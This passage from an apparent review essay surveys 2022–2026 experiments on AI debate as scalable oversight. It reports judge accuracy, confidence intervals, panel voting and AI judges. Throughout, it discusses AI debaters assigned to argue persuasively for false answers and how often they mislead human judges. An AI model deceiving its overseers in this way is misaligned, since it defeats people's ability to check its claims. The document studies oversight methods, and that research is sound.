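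Value judgments raise a different problem, because dividing one produces more value judgments. The claim that the savings from a higher retirement age justify the extra years of work is already short, and dividing it leads to claims such as whether the change is fair to people who started work at sixteen. This isn't a problem in the formal theory, where whatever the human judge says about the final claim counts as correct. But Steiner's worry about verdicts that people would give up on reflection still applies.

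Irving and colleagues wonder whether debate could lead people to give up mistaken moral views. They propose choosing a subject on which people tend to give biased answers on their own, then measuring whether a debate of two or three steps changes the bias. Researchers can do this only where they agree on what an unbiased answer would be, and they may not agree on one for the retirement age.

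## Human judges of AI debates, 2022 to 2026

The judge of an AI debate has to choose between two claims, and since 2022 researchers have measured how often judges choose correctly. The highest scores so far come from experiments in which debaters could show the judge a fact that settled the question, such as a passage from a text. Judges can then choose correctly just by reading it, so a high score doesn't always mean that they recognised the better argument.

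### Quotations from a hidden text

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions tested understanding of a long text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that neither one nor two rounds of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did find a gain from debate. The participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. They could show the judge short excerpts, which the software highlighted as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which they questioned one person who argued for the right answer half the time. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

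Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In consultancies, where it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. An opponent seems to help judges most when the other side can argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

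Judges also differed in skill. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 debates between people they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This mildly supports Irving and Askell's hope of finding "superjudges", although the skill was mostly careful reading.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with a stronger AI debater, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote sixteen drafts of each argument. A model then picked the draft it scored as most likely to persuade. Human judges got 88% right with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In further tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Yudkowsky's argument about search gives reason to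 fear the opposite result for debate, though sixteen drafts is a very small search.

The rules on quotations probably contributed a lot to this result. The software compared every quotation with the story, and judges were instructed to trust only those that matched. A dishonest debater could choose excerpts and put a slant on them, but couldn't invent any. Anyone who reads English can usually tell what a passage from a story implies. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the judges had always met the recognition condition but lacked information, which the quotations supplied.

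Quotations might help with some technical questions too. In the dispute over the left adjoint, Bob could quote a textbook that defines "unique" as unique up to isomorphism. A judge who trusts textbooks could then rule for him without knowing what an isomorphism is. But this works only for questions that a reliable source has already answered, which excludes new research.

### Questions with no hidden text

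*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used AI models as judges and included questions for which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions. This is an easy comparison to win, because a judge who always believes an adviser that is wrong half the time will score 50%. Debate also beat judges answering alone, which is harder, when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, although judges did better still if they read the article themselves. On questions in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, which involved no hidden text, debate brought little or no improvement over judges answering alone.

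Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 participants four hard two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with a version of GPT-3.5. Half also read a one-round debate in which the AI system made a case for each answer. That half got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 380 answers in each group. The AI system alone got 75%, so people would have done just as well by accepting its answers.

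Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people do well with AI help in other experiments by answering the questions they know and deferring to the AI system on the rest. This looks like successful oversight until the AI system makes a mistake on something the person doesn't know. Deferring is harder when two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers, because the judge can't tell which answer the model would have given by itself and has to find some other reason to prefer one side.

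### Judges who already have an opinion

The people who judged debates about science-fiction stories had no prior opinions about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited judges who already had views about COVID-19, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy in each round.

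Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues put more emphasis on debate's 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges, but about half of that advantage came from consultancy lowering these judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

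Adding an opponent made people harder to persuade, especially of something false. A lone AI consultant arguing against a mainstream judge's first answer talked the judge out of a wrong answer 78% of the time and out of a right one 61% of the time. In debates, the rates work out to 43% for wrong answers and 13% for right ones.

This was a fairly mild test of prior beliefs. Before the debates, the sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly and the mainstream judges 64.2%, so a person's general view of the pandemic made little difference to these questions. The debaters could also cite reference sources. According to two AI models that classified the arguments, the debaters raised conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, so the judges again received evidence along with the reasoning. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims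 about climate change and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

### Non-experts on unfamiliar science

A study that Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026 came closer to the situation that developers have in mind. It included 507 judgments by people with no expertise in the subject, who had no hidden text to learn about and no verified quotations to rely on. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement in each pair. One pair concerned the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor. The true statement was that it had released a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never produced a plasma.

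Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant first said what they believed about the topic in general, for instance whether anyone had achieved controlled fusion. They then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. Each person judged only one debate and was told not to look anything up.

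Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where a single copy of Claude argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose in both groups, but more in the consultancy group (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than in the main debate group (from 58 to 68).

### Were the judges better than guessing?

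The 16-point rise looks large partly because the group started so low. If the debate had only confused people into answering at random, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The final figure should therefore be compared with 50% as well as with the starting 41%.

It represents 53 correct answers from 92 people. The standard error is

√(0.576 × 0.424 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points,

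which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 68%. Ninety-two coin tosses would produce 53 or more heads about 9% of the time. The final accuracy of this group is therefore not enough to show that its members did better than guess.

Of the 54 people who had been wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four (11%) of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. If people had merely become undecided and picked at random, both groups should have switched about equally often, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

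Two other groups add to the evidence from these 92 judgments. They read the same kind of debate and answered again before a discussion, so up to that point they had done exactly what the main group did. The table combines the groups. The last two columns show the rates c and e from the earlier accounting formula.

| What people had read | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
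|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| A debate (main group) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| A debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| A debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| All debate readers | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

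With 324 people, the confidence interval runs from about 53% to 64%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing. Indecision can't explain the improvement, because the combined group started at 48.5% and random answers would have left it near 50%. The interval is probably a little too narrow, since there were only ten topics and people who judged the same topic may have made the same mistakes. Still, this is decent evidence that ordinary people can get some information about the truth from a debate on an unfamiliar subject.

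With only a consultant, people changed right and wrong answers about equally often, as one would expect from judges who can't tell good advice from bad. Adding an opponent cut the share of right answers they gave up from 44% to 16% but hardly changed the share of wrong answers they corrected. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, an opponent also led people to give up fewer right answers, but they corrected fewer wrong ones too.

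The advantage over guessing is still small. A developer who rewarded the winning debater would reward the wrong one about 41% of the time. But on Irving and Askell's reasoning, training might favour honesty as long as honest debaters win more than half the time on each kind of question with the developer's own judges.

How well people judged the debates depended heavily on what they had believed beforehand. After reading the debates, people who had started with the right general belief about the topic chose the true statement 70% of the time. Those who had started with the wrong one chose it only 44% of the time. Debate had helped this second group a good deal, but they still did worse than chance.

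### An argument or a remembered fact?

It is unclear what the successful judges had recognised. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The opponent had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, and argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

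Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle this at once without following the argument, because the debate only reminds them of something they already knew. In the fusion debate, however, a reader who has never heard of the reactor can't check either the record or the claim that there wasn't one. Like Goldman's novice, that reader can only judge which story sounds more plausible.

The rules may also have made lying harder than usual. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a general position on the topic, so that the two sides couldn't drift towards agreement. The dishonest debater in the supersonic debate therefore had to deny that such aircraft worked at all. A debater free to choose its own lie would probably have admitted that Concorde existed and disputed the date or scope of the ban. The debaters also followed written instructions and had not been trained to win, so the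 experiment can't show how judges would cope with a debater that had learned from thousands of earlier verdicts.

On the other hand, the questions could have been unfairly hard. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources but had no experts check them, so any mistakes would have made some good judges look wrong.

To test whether people learn something from a debate that they can use elsewhere, another group of participants read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse than the main group to 15 points better, so the result is compatible with both complete transfer and no transfer.

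Confident judges were right more often. Among the judges of debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. (This figure comes from a slightly different set of judges than the 324 in the table.) A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts. Prior beliefs would still influence those verdicts, since some people are confident because they think they already know the answer. Many questions would also be left without a usable verdict. At a threshold of 85, only 28% of the judgments remained, and accuracy was hardly any higher.

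### Voting works, talking doesn't

Most of the early evidence for the argumentative theory came from groups, which raises the question of whether several judges do better than one. Carro and colleagues tried two ways of combining judges. In the first, the judges never met, and the researchers sorted 216 existing judgments into 72 panels of three. A simple majority was right in 45 panels (62.5%). Giving more confident judges more weight raised this to 47 panels (65.3%), the best result for human judges in the study.

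The improvement over single judges is about what arithmetic would predict. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 = 63%.

Weighting votes by confidence may have helped, but it beat a simple majority by only two panels. It also couldn't reliably correct mistakes that panel members shared. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

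In the second approach, 127 judges read the debate and answered, then discussed it in online chat rooms of two to four participants. A member of the research team opened each discussion, encouraged everyone to contribute and closed it after three to ten minutes. The judges then answered again alone. The number who were right went from 80 (63.0%) before the discussion to 79 (62.2%) after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

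Mercier and Sperber expect people to reason best when they exchange arguments with others who disagree, but here the exchange had no detectable effect. Only 13 people changed their answer during the discussion, six for the better and seven for the worse. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of six points to a gain of five, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one anything like the gains on logic puzzles. The students in Neuchâtel, for example, raised their success rate on the marriage puzzle from 22% to 63% when they discussed it.

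The small size of the groups could partly explain why discussion didn't improve accuracy as the theory predicts. If two judges are each right 63% of the time and answer independently, they will agree in 53% of cases before any discussion. According to Mercier, people who agree mostly reinforce each other, which would explain why confidence rose while accuracy didn't. The short sessions are a weaker explanation, since Carro and colleagues cite earlier research in which small groups improved their collective accuracy after only one minute of discussion.

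A better explanation is that nobody could demonstrate the answer. Someone who had solved the marriage puzzle could show the others that the answer was yes by going through the two cases, but someone who believed that the fusion reactor had set a record could only repeat what the honest debater had said. Everyone had read the same six messages and had been instructed not to look for more evidence. Based on Laughlin's work, we would expect such groups to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was correct.

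On this reading, the result doesn't contradict Mercier and Sperber, who didn't claim that truth would win without a convincing demonstration. But it is still somewhat disappointing for the theory, because Mercier reports that discussion improves medical diagnoses and judicial decisions, which people usually can't prove to each other either. Alternatively, the AI debaters may have already made every useful point, leaving the judges with nothing to add. A group that discussed the statements without first reading a debate would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

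Adding AI models to the discussion made little difference. In another version, each person talked to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. The number of correct answers rose from 57 to 60 out of 105, which could easily be due to chance. Voting is the cheaper of the two methods for a developer and, on this evidence, the better one.

### AI models as judges

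Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. The small models favoured whichever argument came first. In one set of tests, Gemma judges whose instructions contained the correct general belief were right 72% of the time when the correct argument came first and 20% when it came second.

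Elasky and colleagues examined why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others, using programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution, and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the critic said a program fails. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. People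 who judged the fusion debate also had little choice but to treat what the debaters said as testimony.
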